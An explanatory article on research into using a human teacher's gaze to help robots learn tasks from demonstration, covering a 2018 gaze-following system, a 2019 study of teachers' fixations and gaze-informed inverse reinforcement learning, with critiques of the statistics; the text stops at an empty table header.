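# Human gaze as a signal for robot learning: the work of Andrea Thomaz, Akanksha Saran and Scott Niekum

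## Why should a robot know where its teacher is looking, and how can it find out?

Learning from demonstration is the branch of robotics in which a person teaches a robot a task by showing it how to do it, instead of writing a program. The teacher needs no technical training, so in principle anyone who can pour pasta from a cup into a bowl can teach a robot to do the same. Between 2018 and 2021, Andrea Thomaz, Akanksha Saran, Scott Niekum and Elaine Schaertl Short, who were all at the University of Texas at Austin or had recently left it, studied whether a robot could learn more from a demonstration by tracking where the teacher looks.

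A teacher can demonstrate a task to a robot in two ways. In kinesthetic teaching, the teacher moves the robot's arm through the task by hand while the robot records the positions of its joints. In a video demonstration, the teacher does the task with their own hands in front of the robot's camera, and the robot has to translate those movements to its own body. Either way, the record usually consists of pairs, each containing a state of the world (cup here, bowl there) and the action the teacher took in that state. A learning program uses these pairs to build a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action in each situation.

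The pairs leave out the reason for the action. *Human Gaze Assisted Artificial Intelligence*, a 2020 review by Zhang, Saran and colleagues, gives the example of a driver who slows down because a pedestrian has appeared. If the street also has a traffic light about to change and a free parking space, any of the three could explain why the driver slowed. A program that attributes the slowing to the parking space will reproduce the driver's behaviour on this street, but then fail to brake for the next pedestrian. A record of the driver's eye movements would have shown that the driver was looking at the pedestrian.

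Some methods try to recover the demonstrator's goal, not just their behaviour. They describe the goal with a reward function, a formula that scores outcomes. It might give a huge penalty for hitting someone and a small one for each second lost. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for behaviour that scores well, while inverse reinforcement learning starts from observed behaviour and searches for a reward function that would explain it. The ambiguity remains because many reward functions can explain the same few actions. Since people tend to look at whatever matters for the reward, Zhang and colleagues suggest a further constraint, that a good reward function should explain the demonstrator's gaze as well as their actions.

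### What the eyes do during a task

People see sharply only in the central one or two degrees of the visual field, about the width of a finger at arm's length. To see detail they have to point the eyes at it. The eyes therefore move in jumps. A fixation is a period, usually 100 to 500 milliseconds, in which they rest on one place. A saccade is the rapid jump to the next place, and takes roughly 20 to 200 milliseconds. (The eyes can also glide along with a moving object, and they counter-rotate to keep the picture steady when the head turns, but fixations carry most of the information here.)

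Psychologists had studied fixations during manual work for decades before roboticists took an interest in gaze. *Understanding Teacher Gaze Patterns for Robot Learning* (Saran, Thomaz and colleagues, 2019) drew on three of their findings. First, Mary Hayhoe and Dana Ballard showed that where people look depends on the task. People often fixate on something other than the most eye-catching spot because they need information from elsewhere. Second, people making tea or moving blocks look almost entirely at the objects involved in the task, and they get each piece of information just before they need it instead of memorising the scene. Third, Randall Flanagan and Roland Johansson found that adults look at the end point of a movement before the hand gets there, whether they are making the movement or watching someone else make it. *Gaze-based intention estimation*, a later review, also treats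 eye movements as an early and reliable sign of which step comes next.

If all this holds for teachers, a robot that knows where its teacher is looking can make a fair guess about which object the next action involves. But the people in these experiments were using their own hands, and someone struggling to move a robot's arm may look at quite different things.

### The people and the papers

Saran was a doctoral student in computer science and the first author of the group's main papers on gaze. The work took place in two laboratories, Niekum's Personal Autonomous Robotics Lab and Thomaz's Socially Intelligent Machines Lab. Short worked in Thomaz's department during the early experiments and had moved to Tufts University by the time the second paper came out. The first gaze project was part of a larger one with the Georgia Institute of Technology. *Scalable Robot Autonomy through Remote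 Operator Assistance and Lifelong Learning*, by Niekum, Thomaz and colleagues, outlines the larger project's plan to put robots to work now, in a hotel for instance, accept that they will get stuck, and have a remote human supervisor teach them how to continue.

The gaze-following system dates from 2018, and the study of where teachers look during demonstrations from 2019. The 2020 review gathered work on gaze from computer vision, language processing, decision-making and robotics, to bring those fields into closer contact. The coverage-based gaze loss, a way of training neural networks with recorded gaze, followed in 2021. In *Understanding Acoustic Patterns of Human Teachers Demonstrating Manipulation Tasks to Robots*, Saran, Desai and colleagues (2022) then analysed the speech of 18 teachers and found that how much they talked, and how expressively, carried information about the steps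 of the task and about errors.

### Glasses or a camera

A robot can find out where its teacher is looking in two ways. The first is for the teacher to wear an eye tracker, typically a pair of glasses that shines infrared light on the eyes and computes their direction from the reflections. In *Eyes ahead*, a review of humanoid robots that follow human gaze, Neuber, Culemann and colleagues (2026) still rank this as the most precise method. Chong, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting Attended Visual Targets in Video*, list its drawbacks as calibration, compliance, cost and battery life. The glasses in the 2019 study recorded gaze 50 times a second but did not calibrate well for two of the 20 people who wore them. People are also unlikely to want to put on special glasses every time they teach a household robot a task.

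The alternative is to estimate the gaze from the robot's own camera. This requires nothing of the teacher, but the eyes take up very few pixels in the picture, so many systems use the direction of the head instead, which is less accurate. In one experiment that Neuber and colleagues tabulate, with ten people and the humanoid robot iCub, the robot identified the target 60.6% of the time from the head and 81.5% from the eyes. Another earlier system drew a 40-degree cone around the direction of the head and counted everything inside it as attended to. One metre away, such a cone is about 73 centimetres across, wide enough to include two neighbouring objects on a table, such as a cup and a bowl, without showing which one the teacher is looking at.

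### The gaze-following system of 2018

In *Human Gaze Following for Human-Robot Interaction*, Saran, Majumdar and colleagues tried to identify the single object a person is looking at (referential gaze) in real time, using one ordinary camera. They also wanted the robot to notice when the person was looking at it (mutual gaze). The camera, a Kinect, sat on the robot's head about where its eyes would be.

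The system has three parts that run side by side. A face detector finds the person's face in each frame and smooths its position over the last three frames. An object detector called YOLO draws a rectangular box around each object it recognises. The researchers had trained it further on four household items, including a mug, a bowl, a pitcher and a can of Pringles. The third part estimates the direction of gaze, and for this the group borrowed a neural network from Recasens, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Where are they looking?*

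That network has two pathways. The face pathway takes an image of the face and its location in the picture, and produces a heat map of 13 by 13 cells covering the whole picture, with higher values where the person is more likely to be looking. The saliency pathway takes the whole picture and is meant to pick out things worth looking at, regardless of the person. The original network multiplies the two maps cell by cell and passes the result through further layers, which output the coordinates of a single point.

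Saran and colleagues removed the saliency pathway. When they plotted its map for several users, the hot spots stayed in place, though they had expected them to move from object to object as the person looked around. With a fixed camera and a fixed table, the map barely changed, so it added almost no information about which object the person was looking at. They then tried a saliency map of their own, with extra weight on the objects YOLO had found, but accuracy did not improve. They think the network had learned from its training pictures to favour certain regions, and that "saliency" was a misleading name because the pathway's output was unrelated to what mattered in the task.

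So they kept the face pathway's heat map and combined it with the object boxes directly. They stretch the 13 by 13 map to the size of the picture and compute, for each box k,

score(k) = (sum of the heat values inside box k) ÷ (area of box k).

The method picks the object with the highest score. Dividing by the box's area keeps a large object from scoring highest just because of its size. Suppose the pitcher's box covers 6,000 pixels and contains 30 units of heat, while the mug's covers 1,500 and contains 12. The pitcher has more heat in total, but the mug has more per pixel (0.008 against 0.005), so the method picks the mug.

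Detecting mutual gaze needed a different method, because the original network can't handle a person who looks straight into the camera. Its heat map is concentrated in one region of the picture when a person looks at an object, but spreads over the whole picture when the person faces the camera. The group trained a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many small decision trees (20 in this case), to tell the two patterns apart. They chose this over another neural network because they had little training data.

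The whole system processed 7 to 15 frames a second on a graphics card of the time. That is too slow to track saccades and just about fast enough for fixations, though at 7 frames a second a short fixation of 100 milliseconds can fall between two frames.

### How well it worked

Ten people took part in the test, five men and five women. Each faced the robot across a table with the four objects roughly 15 inches (38 centimetres) apart, and stared for five seconds at whatever an observer told them to. There were five layouts: objects in a row with the person seated, the same with the person standing, a row with magazines added as clutter, objects scattered over the table, and objects stacked.

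The group compared their system with the complete network of Recasens and colleagues and with OpenFace, a free toolkit that computes the direction of each eye and was built on pictures of people looking at computer screens. Neither identifies an object, so the researchers assigned each prediction to the nearest box. They evaluated the results with the F1 score, which combines how often a system is right when it identifies an object with the share of that object's frames it catches. A perfect system gets 1, and random guessing among four objects gets about 0.25. They also measured how many places off the answers were on average, counting a neighbouring object as one.

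| Layout | OpenFace: F1 (places off) | Recasens and colleagues: F1 (places off) | 2018 system: F1 (places off) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row, person seated | 0.301 (0.778) | 0.372 (0.656) | 0.533 (0.430) |
| Row, person standing | 0.266 (0.726) | 0.369 (0.465) | 0.474 (0.579) |
| Row with magazines | 0.298 (0.598) | 0.382 (0.666) | 0.530 (0.432) |
| Scattered | 0.311 (0.710) | 0.605 (0.313) | 0.577 (0.459) |
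| Stacked | 0.356 (0.635) | 0.302 (0.687) | 0.345 (0.587) |

Saran and colleagues' figures show their system beating both baselines in three of the five layouts, though their text claims four. Four is correct if the system is compared only with the original network. The original network did better with scattered objects, and OpenFace did slightly better with stacked ones. The system did even less well on the second measure, and it won on both measures in only two layouts, the seated row and the row with magazines. When people stood up, it named the right object more often than the baselines did, but its errors landed further away.

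Some of the new system's advantage may also come from how the researchers set up the comparison. They assigned the original network's predicted point to the box with the nearest corner. This rule puts large objects at a disadvantage, because a point right beside the middle of a tall box is far from all four of its corners. With people seated, the new system gained most on the two largest objects, the Pringles can and the pitcher. A fairer rule, such as distance to the nearest edge, might have shrunk the gap. The researchers say that other rules were possible.

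Object size causes errors in the new system too. It fails more often on small objects and is biased towards the two big ones, despite the division by area. The coarse map is probably part of the reason, since one cell spans a thirteenth of the picture's width and a mug may be little wider than that.

Results were better for mutual gaze. The random forest, trained on eight people and tested on the other two in rotation, reached an F1 score of 0.723 with people seated and 0.742 with people standing. A simple threshold on OpenFace's eye angles scored 0.504 and 0.534, barely better than random guessing, which scores about 0.5 because there are only two possible answers.

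This was not really good enough for a robot to learn from. At a score near 0.53, the robot mistakes the object in a large share of frames, even with a still camera, no object hidden behind another, and people holding their gaze for five seconds. Pooling the frames of a long stare might reduce random errors, but not a consistent bias toward pitchers. A teacher in the middle of a task looks at things only briefly, and Saran and colleagues expected this to be harder. Ten participants was still a respectable number for this field, since 12 of the 29 studies in the tables of Neuber and colleagues tested a single person. For the 2019 study, the group went back to glasses to get accurate fixations.

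### Camera-based gaze estimation in 2026

Estimating gaze from camera images has become much more accurate since. The standard test is GazeFollow, a collection of web photographs that Recasens and colleagues published with their network. The usual measure of error is the distance between the predicted point and the point that human annotators marked, with the width and height of the picture each set to 1. The 2015 network had an average error of 0.190, and its creators wrote that it was still far from human performance. Chong and colleagues reached 0.137 in 2020, and Gaze-LLE reached 0.099 in 2025. The best result is now 0.080, from the PaGE model that Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) present in *Towards Practical Human-level Gaze Target Estimation*, compared with 0.096 for individual humans. On the old 13 by 13 map, the average error has fallen from about two and a half cells to about one.

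On the test photographs, "better than humans" means that PaGE comes closer than a single annotator does to the consensus of the roughly ten annotators who marked each photograph. None of the annotators knew where the person in the photograph had really been looking, so the consensus could be wrong. On two video collections, people are still more precise, with errors of 0.051 against PaGE's 0.064 on one and 0.048 against 0.069 on the other.

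Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2025) ran a more telling test for a robot at a table in *Vision-Language Models Mistake Head Orientation for Gaze Direction*. They photographed a person at a table looking at one of two to four objects, much like the Texas set-up, and knew the true target because the person had been told where to look. Gaze-LLE is close to human level on web photographs, but with four objects and the head free to turn naturally, it picked the right object 47% of the time. People were right 76% of the time on a similar set of photographs, and guessing would be right 25% of the time.

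The reason turned out to be reliance on the direction of the head. In some of the photographs, the person moved only their eyes, so they faced one object while looking at another. A smaller version of Gaze-LLE got 16% of these right, which is worse than guessing, as one would expect of a model that follows the direction of the face. In most web photographs the head and eyes point the same way, so a model has few examples from which to learn the difference. When Zhang and colleagues trained the model further on their own photographs, its accuracy on those where head and eyes pointed at different objects rose to 34%. This supports their view that the training data are the main cause, although 34% is still poor.

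General-purpose vision-language models, the chatbots that accept pictures as well as text, show the same weakness more strongly. GPT-5.2 scored 31% with four objects and effectively ignored the eyes. On GazeFollow, Ye and colleagues measured an error of 0.128 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, about the same as specialised models in 2020 and 2021. *Eyes on VLM* (2026), a benchmark of general-purpose models, reports that further training on gaze improves them substantially but leaves them well behind specialised models at locating the target. Newer general-purpose models have since come out, so the gap may have narrowed.

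PaGE was not trained on the tabletop photographs, but it gets 72% to 76% of them correct, depending on the version, against 45% for Gaze-LLE. One likely reason is that PaGE processes an enlarged crop of the head separately, which provides more detail about the eyes, and combines it with information from the scene at every stage. Gaze-LLE relies on features of the whole picture plus a marker for where the head is. Saran and colleagues had done roughly the reverse in 2018, keeping the pathway for the face and dropping the one for the scene. The smallest version of PaGE scores 72%, the same as the largest, with about a twenty-fifth of the computation. Ye and colleagues consider it light enough to run in real time on a robot.

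## What do teachers look at, and what does it reveal that their actions do not?

Accurate gaze tracking helps a robot only if teachers look at something informative, and nobody knew whether they do so while moving a robot's arm by hand. In the 2019 study, Saran and colleagues recorded the same people teaching the same tasks both with their own hands and by moving the robot's arm. The most interesting result comes from a task in which people put a ladle in the same place for two different reasons.

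### The experiment

The group recruited 20 people, 14 men and 6 women. Ten had operated or worked with a robot arm before, and the other ten had never operated a robot. The paper calls them experts and novices, though "expert" here means only some experience with a robot arm. After the researchers discarded noisy and incomplete recordings, 16 people remained for each task: eight experts and eight novices for pouring, and seven experts and nine novices for the ladle.

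In the pouring task, two cups of pasta and two empty bowls stood on a table. Each teacher poured the green cup into the red bowl and then the yellow cup into the blue bowl, three times with their own hands (a video demonstration) and three times by moving the robot's arm (kinesthetic teaching). In the ladle task, the table held a purple cup, a yellow bowl of pasta, a red plate and an orange cup. One instruction was to place a green ladle to the left of the red plate, and the other was to place it to the right of the yellow bowl. Each teacher followed each instruction once by hand and once by guiding the arm, which already held the ladle. The researchers varied the order of tasks and demonstrations from teacher to teacher but kept the positions of the objects the same.

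A video demonstration lasted between 1.5 and about 25 seconds, while a kinesthetic one lasted between two and seven minutes. Kinesthetic teaching took longer partly because the teachers moved the arm to one position at a time and had the robot save each as a keyframe, rather than guiding it through the task in one go. Some saved several keyframes during a single pour, tilting the gripper a little further each time, while others saved only one.

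Afterwards the researchers labelled each keyframe with its action, such as reaching, grasping, transporting or pouring. They also noted each action's reference frame, the object that the movement relates to. This is the cup for reaching and grasping, and the bowl for transporting and pouring. The video demonstrations had no keyframes, so the researchers added them by hand.

The glasses recorded the teacher's view with a forward-facing camera and gave the position of the gaze in that picture 50 times a second. To turn these positions into fixations on objects, the group used three filters:

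- **Speed.** They discarded moments when the gaze was moving very fast, since these were probably saccades.
- **Colour.** They drew a circle with a radius of 100 pixels around the gaze point. If the colour of one object filled most of the circle, they took the teacher to be looking at that object.
- **Duration.** If the gaze stayed on the object for more than 100 milliseconds, or about five measurements in a row, they counted a fixation.

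The circle is fairly large. Onkhar, Dodou and de Winter (2023), in *Evaluating the Tobii Pro Glasses 2 and 3*, tested the same model of glasses and recorded video 1,920 pixels wide. At that resolution, the circle spans about a tenth of the picture. Its size makes the method tolerant of small tracking errors, but a teacher who looks at the space between two objects may register as looking at neither. In the ladle task, the ladle has to go in that space, so the measurements probably miss some looks at the target and mostly capture looks at the plate and the bowl.

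### One place, two reasons

The instructions to put the ladle "left of the plate" and "right of the bowl" both meant the gap between the two, so a robot that recorded only the action would have recorded much the same thing under either one. This ambiguity matters only if someone rearranges the table. If the plate is moved to the far end, for example, the robot has to determine whether the ladle belongs beside the plate or the bowl, and it can't tell from where the ladle ended up.

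In both kinds of demonstration, teachers looked longer on average at the plate when the instruction mentioned the plate, and longer at the bowl when it mentioned the bowl. The difference was statistically significant (p < 0.01) for video demonstrations and for novices guiding the robot's arm. Saran and colleagues do not report a significant difference for experts guiding the arm, and the summary on their conference poster omits this exception. With only seven experts, the test could easily have missed a real effect. It is also possible that people who are used to robot arms look at the reference object less.

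The comparison is a good one because each person followed both instructions at the same table. If people liked looking at a bright yellow bowl, they would look at it more under both instructions, and this preference could not produce a difference between the two.

An effect of the wording is harder to rule out. The instruction mentioned either the plate or the bowl, and people tend to look at things they have just heard about. Burigo and Knoeferle (2015), in *Visual Attention during Spatial Language Comprehension*, tracked people's eyes as they looked at three objects and listened to sentences such as "The box is above the sausage." The listeners mostly looked at each object as they heard about it or slightly before. *Crossmodal Language Comprehension*, a review, describes this response as almost involuntary in simple or familiar scenes. So a teacher who has just been thinking about the words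 "red plate" might look at the plate more, even if they are not using it to position the ladle.

This explanation is more plausible for video demonstrations, some of which lasted only two seconds, than for kinesthetic ones. Listeners in language experiments shift their gaze during a sentence or shortly afterwards, and that effect should have worn off several minutes into moving a robot's arm. Novices showed the difference in kinesthetic teaching too, which is some evidence that the goal itself guided their gaze.

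A cleaner experiment would convey the goal without words. For example, the researchers could show people photographs of several differently arranged tables on which the ladle always lies beside the plate, and let them work out the rule. This matters in practice because a teacher at home acts on their own goal, without first hearing a researcher name an object. The group still went on to use these recordings to infer goals from gaze.

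### Using your own hands and using the robot's

When people poured with their own hands, they usually looked at the object the action was about, called its reference frame. During reaching, grasping, transporting and pouring, their fixations matched the reference frame at least 75% of the time for experts and at least 70% for novices. These rates are high for a table with four objects on it, though they come only from each person's first demonstration. A robot that assumed the teacher was looking at the reference frame would usually be right.

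Teachers' gaze was much messier during kinesthetic teaching, because they kept glancing at the gripper between looks at the objects. Across all the pouring demonstrations, they switched targets 12 times as many times in total as in the video demonstrations, partly because kinesthetic teaching takes longer. Over both tasks, the group had 124 minutes of kinesthetic recordings and 27 minutes of video demonstrations, a ratio of 4.6. If the ratio was similar for pouring alone, teachers switched targets about two and a half times as often per minute.

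One likely cause is that people can feel where their own hand is without looking, but can't feel where a robot's gripper is. Research on artificial hands is consistent with this. In *Visuomotor behaviours when using a myoelectric prosthesis*, Sobuh, Kenney and colleagues (2014) asked seven people with intact arms to pour water from a carton, first with their own hand and then with a motorised artificial hand fitted over the arm. While reaching and grasping with the artificial hand, they spent around 90% of their visual attention on the hand or on the part of the carton they were about to grip. About two weeks of training sessions did not change this. If the same is true of robot arms, practice alone may not make kinesthetic teachers' gaze much less noisy.

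Steering a robot by joystick has a similar effect. In *Eye-Hand Behavior in Human-Robot Shared Manipulation*, Aronson, Santini and colleagues (2018) had people use a joystick to position a robot arm's fork above one of three bites of food. Of the 24 participants, 16 provided usable gaze data. In 76% of trials, people glanced at their chosen bite before moving the arm, much as they would before reaching with their own hand. But only about 14% of individual joystick movements were preceded by such a glance within a second. People also checked the food while moving the arm, more often when sliding the fork across the plate than when rotating it, and sometimes looked back and forth between the fork and the food, probably to judge the distance.

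So a teacher may look at an object because they are heading for it or checking whether they have reached it, and may look at the gripper only because the arm is hard to control. Both kinds of checking make it harder for a robot to infer the goal from gaze. The problem extends beyond these two set-ups. Ishida, Matsubara and colleagues (2025), in *Where Do Humans Look When Demonstrating to Robots?*, also found that some robot-like demonstration devices shift people's gaze from the objects towards the robot's hand.

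Some of the irregularity in the gaze data may also come from the eye tracker. Onkhar and colleagues found that the glasses were less accurate for people who reported a higher workload. Moving a robot's arm for several minutes is harder work than pouring pasta, so the kinesthetic recordings may contain more measurement error as well as more glances.

### Where one action ends and the next begins

A robot that learns a long task usually does better if it can divide the task into separate actions. The keyframes are possible dividing points, but only some of them, the step keyframes, mark a change from one action to another, such as from transporting to pouring. Others fall in the middle of an action, like the second of three positions in a slow pour. If people look at a new object when they start a new action, gaze should help distinguish step keyframes from the others.

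To test this, Saran and colleagues found the object each teacher looked at most in the three seconds before a keyframe and in the three seconds after it. For experts, the object changed at 27.85% of step keyframes and 15.79% of the others. For novices, it changed at 24.51% and 19.44%. The differences are in the expected direction, but the paper gives no significance test for them.

They are also small. Suppose half of all keyframes are boundaries. If a robot learns that an expert's gaze moved to a new object at a keyframe, the chance that the keyframe is a boundary rises from 50% to about 64%. For a novice, it rises to only 56%. Learning that the main object stayed the same is even less useful, since this happened at nearly three quarters of the experts' real boundaries.

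This is partly due to the task. Reaching for a cup and grasping it are different actions, but both have the cup as their reference frame, so the teacher has no reason to look elsewhere between them. The same is true of carrying the cup to a bowl and pouring into it. Saran and colleagues think gaze may not be enough on its own and suggest combining it with other information. They did this in a separate test, adding gaze to a neural network that recognised the current action from video.

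### Do beginners watch the gripper?

Novices looked at the gripper more than experts did on average, as might be expected since they struggle more with the arm, but the difference was far from statistically significant (p = 0.813 for pouring and 0.178 for the ladle task). A p-value of 0.813 means that if experience made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 81% of the time. Both groups spent more time looking at the relevant objects than at the gripper.

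The Texas data do not show that beginners watch the robot's gripper more than experts do, although a heading in the paper presents this as a finding. The tendency may still be real. In *Eye tracking reveals expert gaze patterns during intracytoplasmic sperm injection*, a study of people injecting egg cells under a microscope, novices often looked at the tip of the needle while experts kept their eyes on a landmark in the cell. This difference appeared when they rotated the cell but not when they punctured it.

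### How much can 16 people show?

Teachers spent far more time looking at relevant objects than at anything else, in both tasks and both kinds of demonstration. This was the strongest result statistically and the least surprising. For pouring, F(1,46) was 100.94 in video demonstrations and F(1,40) was 762.80 in kinesthetic ones. F compares the difference between groups with the ordinary variation inside them, so values this high are very unlikely to be chance. However, all four objects in the pouring task were part of the task, so "irrelevant" meant only the rest of the surroundings. A robot would face a harder distinction on a cluttered kitchen counter. The ladle task was a slightly better test because it included two unused cups.

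The second number in brackets, the degrees of freedom, depends on how many independent observations went into the test. With 16 people in two groups, it should be 14. It is 46 instead, which corresponds to 48 observations, or three demonstrations from each person. The researchers therefore seem to have treated every demonstration as if it came from a different person.

*The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies* (Lazic, 2010) explains the error with an almost identical example, in which researchers test ten rats on each of three days and analyse the results as 30 independent measurements. Results from the same animal or person tend to be similar, so three demonstrations by one teacher contain less information than one demonstration by each of three teachers. In Lazic's example, the correct analysis raises the p-value from 0.045 to 0.069, so the result is no longer significant.

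In the worst case, each person's three demonstrations would be exactly alike, and the extra two would add nothing. The F value for the main result, from video demonstrations, would then fall from about 101 to about 31, which is still very strong evidence with 14 degrees of freedom. A weaker result, that experts and novices differed in how long they fixated during kinesthetic pouring (F(1,40) = 20.39), would be affected more. Its p-value would rise from well below 0.01 to around 0.02 or 0.03. The problem affects the ladle experiment less, because each person gave only one demonstration for each combination of instruction and teaching method.

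The simplicity of the set-up is a bigger limitation. Every teacher saw the same layout, and the ladle result comes from a single pair of objects. The colour filter worked because the objects had clearly different colours, and it would fail in a cupboard full of white crockery. Saran and colleagues say that gaze patterns might change in more complex tasks. They would like to study tasks that require searching and planning, and tasks where the path of the movement matters as well as its end point. (Wiping a table would be one, since no single object marks the goal.) They also acknowledge the cost of eye trackers and hope that cameras can replace them.

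Other researchers cannot rerun the statistics on the original data. Saran, Short and colleagues (2019) explain in the notes to their published code that their ethics board's rules do not allow them to release the participants' data, so they supply dummy data instead. To find out whether the ladle result holds up, researchers would have to repeat the experiment, preferably with more people and without mentioning the plate or the bowl.

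## Can gaze tell a robot which goal a demonstration was for?

Saran and colleagues found that teachers looked longer at the plate or at the bowl depending on their instruction, and then fed the looking times into a learning program. The program also received the position of a ladle, which lay between the two objects, and had to infer whether the teacher wanted it beside the plate or the bowl. It used Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir introduced in 2007. This method assigns a probability to each candidate reward function rather than choosing a single one.

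### Two goals that fit equally well

The calculation follows Bayes' rule:

P(R | D) ∝ P(D | R) × P(R)

R is a candidate reward function and D is the set of demonstrations. The prior, P(R), is the probability of R before the robot has seen any demonstrations. The likelihood, P(D | R), is the probability that a teacher with that goal would have acted as this teacher did. Multiplying the two for each candidate, and scaling the results so that they add up to 1, gives the posterior, P(R | D), the probability of R given the demonstrations.

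The likelihood depends on how reliably people act on their goals. Nobody puts a ladle in exactly the best place every time, so the method assumes a softmax rule, under which better actions are more likely but no action is impossible:

P(a | s, R) = e^(c × Q(s, a)) ÷ (sum of e^(c × Q(s, b)) over all available actions b)

Q(s, a) is the total reward the teacher can expect after taking action a in state s and doing as well as possible from then on. The ladle task takes only one action, so Q is the reward for where the ladle ends up. The parameter c represents confidence in the teacher. At c = 0 the teacher acts at random, and as c grows the teacher comes closer to always picking the best action.

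Suppose a table has ten possible places for the ladle, and a reward function gives 1 point for the gap and 0 for the other nine. With c = 5, a teacher with this goal would choose the gap about 94% of the time. A teacher who wanted the ladle at the far left edge would choose the gap less than 1% of the time, so one demonstration makes that goal very improbable. But "right of the bowl" and "left of the plate" both assign 1 point to the gap, so the demonstration has a likelihood of about 94% under either goal. Repeating it at the same table multiplies both likelihoods by the same number and leaves them tied.

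### Adding the looking times

Saran and colleagues built the reward functions from radial basis functions, which are smooth bumps that are highest at their centre and fade with distance. Each object has five, one at its centre and one at each of four corners around it. The reward for putting the ladle at position x is

R(x) = sum over all objects i and bumps j of w(i, j) × exp(−‖x − c(i, j)‖² ÷ σ(i)²),

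where c(i, j) is the centre of a bump, σ(i) sets its width and w(i, j) is its weight. Learning the goal means finding the weights. For "right of the bowl", the true reward function has a weight of 0.5 on each of the two bumps at the bowl's right-hand corners and 0 on everything else. The bumps move with their object, so the robot can still use the reward function after someone rearranges the table.

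The gaze term replaces the prior. It compares the objects in pairs, using the time f(i) that the teacher spent looking at object i and the sum w(i) of that object's five weights:

P(R | G) = −(sum over all pairs of I(i, j) × f(i) ÷ f(j))

G stands for the gaze data. I(i, j) is 1 if the teacher looked at i longer than at j but the reward function gives j more weight, and 0 otherwise. For example, if a teacher looked at the plate for 3 seconds and at the bowl for 1 second, a reward function centred on the bowl ranks the two objects in the wrong order and gets a penalty of 3 ÷ 1 = 3. One centred on the plate gets no penalty.

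The formula can't be right as printed, because it gives only zero or negative values for a probability. Taken literally, it would also make the method ignore the demonstration, since every reward function that agreed with the gaze would have a posterior of zero, whether or not it explained where the ladle went. On their poster, Saran and colleagues describe the term only as a penalty on reward functions that violate the ranking. The most natural reading is that the formula gives the logarithm of the prior. The bowl-centred reward function in the example would then have a prior of e⁻³, or about 0.05, relative to 1 for the plate-centred one. Since the action fits both equally well, the plate would have a probability of about 95%.

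Even on this reading, the penalty jumps from 0 to just over 1 as soon as one looking time exceeds the other, so a difference of a few hundredths of a second can decide which goal comes out ahead. If the teacher never looks at the bowl, which could easily happen by chance in a two-second demonstration, the ratio is infinite and the program rules out the bowl.

The term also doesn't show which side of an object the teacher has in mind, because it sums the object's five weights. The robot has to infer the side from where the ladle ended up.

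### The test on 100 table layouts

To test the program, Saran and colleagues gave it one or five ambiguous demonstrations, with or without the looking times. They then simulated 100 different arrangements of the plate and bowl, and in each one the program chose the place that scored highest under the reward function it had inferred.

They measured the error in two ways. Policy loss is the true reward of the best place minus the true reward of the place the program chose. It is 0 for a perfect choice and cannot exceed 1 here, because the true weights add up to 1. Placement loss is the distance between the chosen place and the correct one.

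| Demonstrations | Instruction | Policy loss: without gaze → with gaze | Placement loss: without gaze → with gaze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five video | Bowl | 0.678 → 0.046 | 0.536 → 0.068 |
| Five video | Plate | 0.036 → 0.021 | 0.064 → 0.045 |
| Five kinesthetic | Bowl | 0.619 → 0.329 | 0.494 → 0.291 |
| Five kinesthetic | Plate | 0.081 → 0.032 | 0.102 → 0.063 |
| One video | Bowl | 0.486 → 0.098 | 0.383 → 0.102 |
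| One video | Plate | 0.184 → 0.120 | 0.160 → 0.122 |
| One kinesthetic | Bowl | 0.073 → 0.043 | 0.087 → 0.066 |
| One kinesthetic | Plate | 0.666 → 0.225 | 0.492 → 0.191 |

Gaze reduced the error in every row. The "up to 67%" improvement in the paper's abstract is the average, for five video demonstrations, of a 93.2% reduction in policy loss for the bowl and a 41.7% reduction for the plate. The same average is 53.7% for five kinesthetic demonstrations, 57.3% for one video demonstration and 53.6% for one kinesthetic demonstration.

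Averaging the percentages is misleading because, without gaze, the program did badly on one instruction and fairly well on the other. The two policy losses without gaze add up to about 0.7 in all four conditions, as one would expect from a program that cannot tell the goals apart and ends up favouring one of them. With five demonstrations it favoured the plate, so gaze could improve almost nothing when the plate was the right goal, and nearly all the gain came from the bowl. Gaze reduced the sum of the two losses by 91% for five video demonstrations and 48% for five kinesthetic ones.

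With gaze, going from one video demonstration to five cut the combined loss from 0.22 to 0.07, but the same increase in kinesthetic demonstrations raised it from 0.27 to 0.36. That rise fits the messier gaze the group had recorded when people moved the robot's arm, though without error bars we can't tell whether it is real.

The 100 layouts show how well an inferred reward function carries over to other tables, but they do not make up for the small number of demonstrations. Whether gaze leads to the right reward function depends on the looking times, which came from five demonstrations at most. Sixteen people had provided usable recordings of the task, and Saran and colleagues do not explain how they chose which to use in this test.

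The test was also about as easy as it could be, because only two objects were in question and the true reward function had exactly the form the program assumed. A real teacher might want the ladle parallel to the edge of the table, or within reach of the cook, and a reward function made of bumps around a plate and a bowl could not express either preference.

More importantly, Saran and colleagues did not compare their method with a much simpler rule, which assumes that the goal concerns whichever object the teacher looked at longest. With two objects and an uninformative action, the gaze term amounts to the same rule, so the experiment provides no evidence that the Bayesian inference helps. It should help when the action is informative. For example, if a teacher looks mostly at the bowl but puts the ladle on the far side of the plate, the likelihood can outweigh the gaze term, whereas the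 simple rule would give the wrong answer. Saran and colleagues did not test such a case. They also did not compare gaze with asking the teacher to move the plate and demonstrate again, which would take a few seconds by video and break the tie without an eye tracker.

Two systems from 2026 use gaze to choose between objects when a person makes a request. In *Gaze2Act* (2026), a humanoid robot used a person's gaze, received from a pair of glasses, to pick the intended object from among distractors, find the part of an object to act on, and switch targets partway through. In one test of *HEIR* (2026), a glasses case and a bottle of water were on a table, and a participant asked the robot to "bring me that thing". Without gaze, the robot took the wrong one. In another test, the robot had to fetch a doll from a sofa that it couldn't see. Without gaze, it predicted the sofa in four of six trials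 and a floor cabinet in the other two. With gaze, it consistently chose the sofa. These problems are easier than learning from a demonstration because the person wants the thing they are looking at. A robot learning from a demonstration also has to work out a relation, such as "to the left of", that will still hold when the objects have moved.

### Recognising the current action

The group's other test used the pouring task. Saran and colleagues trained neural networks to identify the current subtask, such as reaching or pouring, from a single video frame recorded by the teacher's glasses. They had about 3,000 frames from video demonstrations and 12,000 from kinesthetic ones.

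Both networks were based on ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, with an added block that relates distant parts of the picture to each other. One used a "non-local" block and the other a more elaborate "compact generalized non-local" block. The gaze-assisted versions also received the coordinates of the gaze point.

| Demonstrations | Network | Accuracy without gaze | Accuracy with gaze |
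|---|---|---|---|
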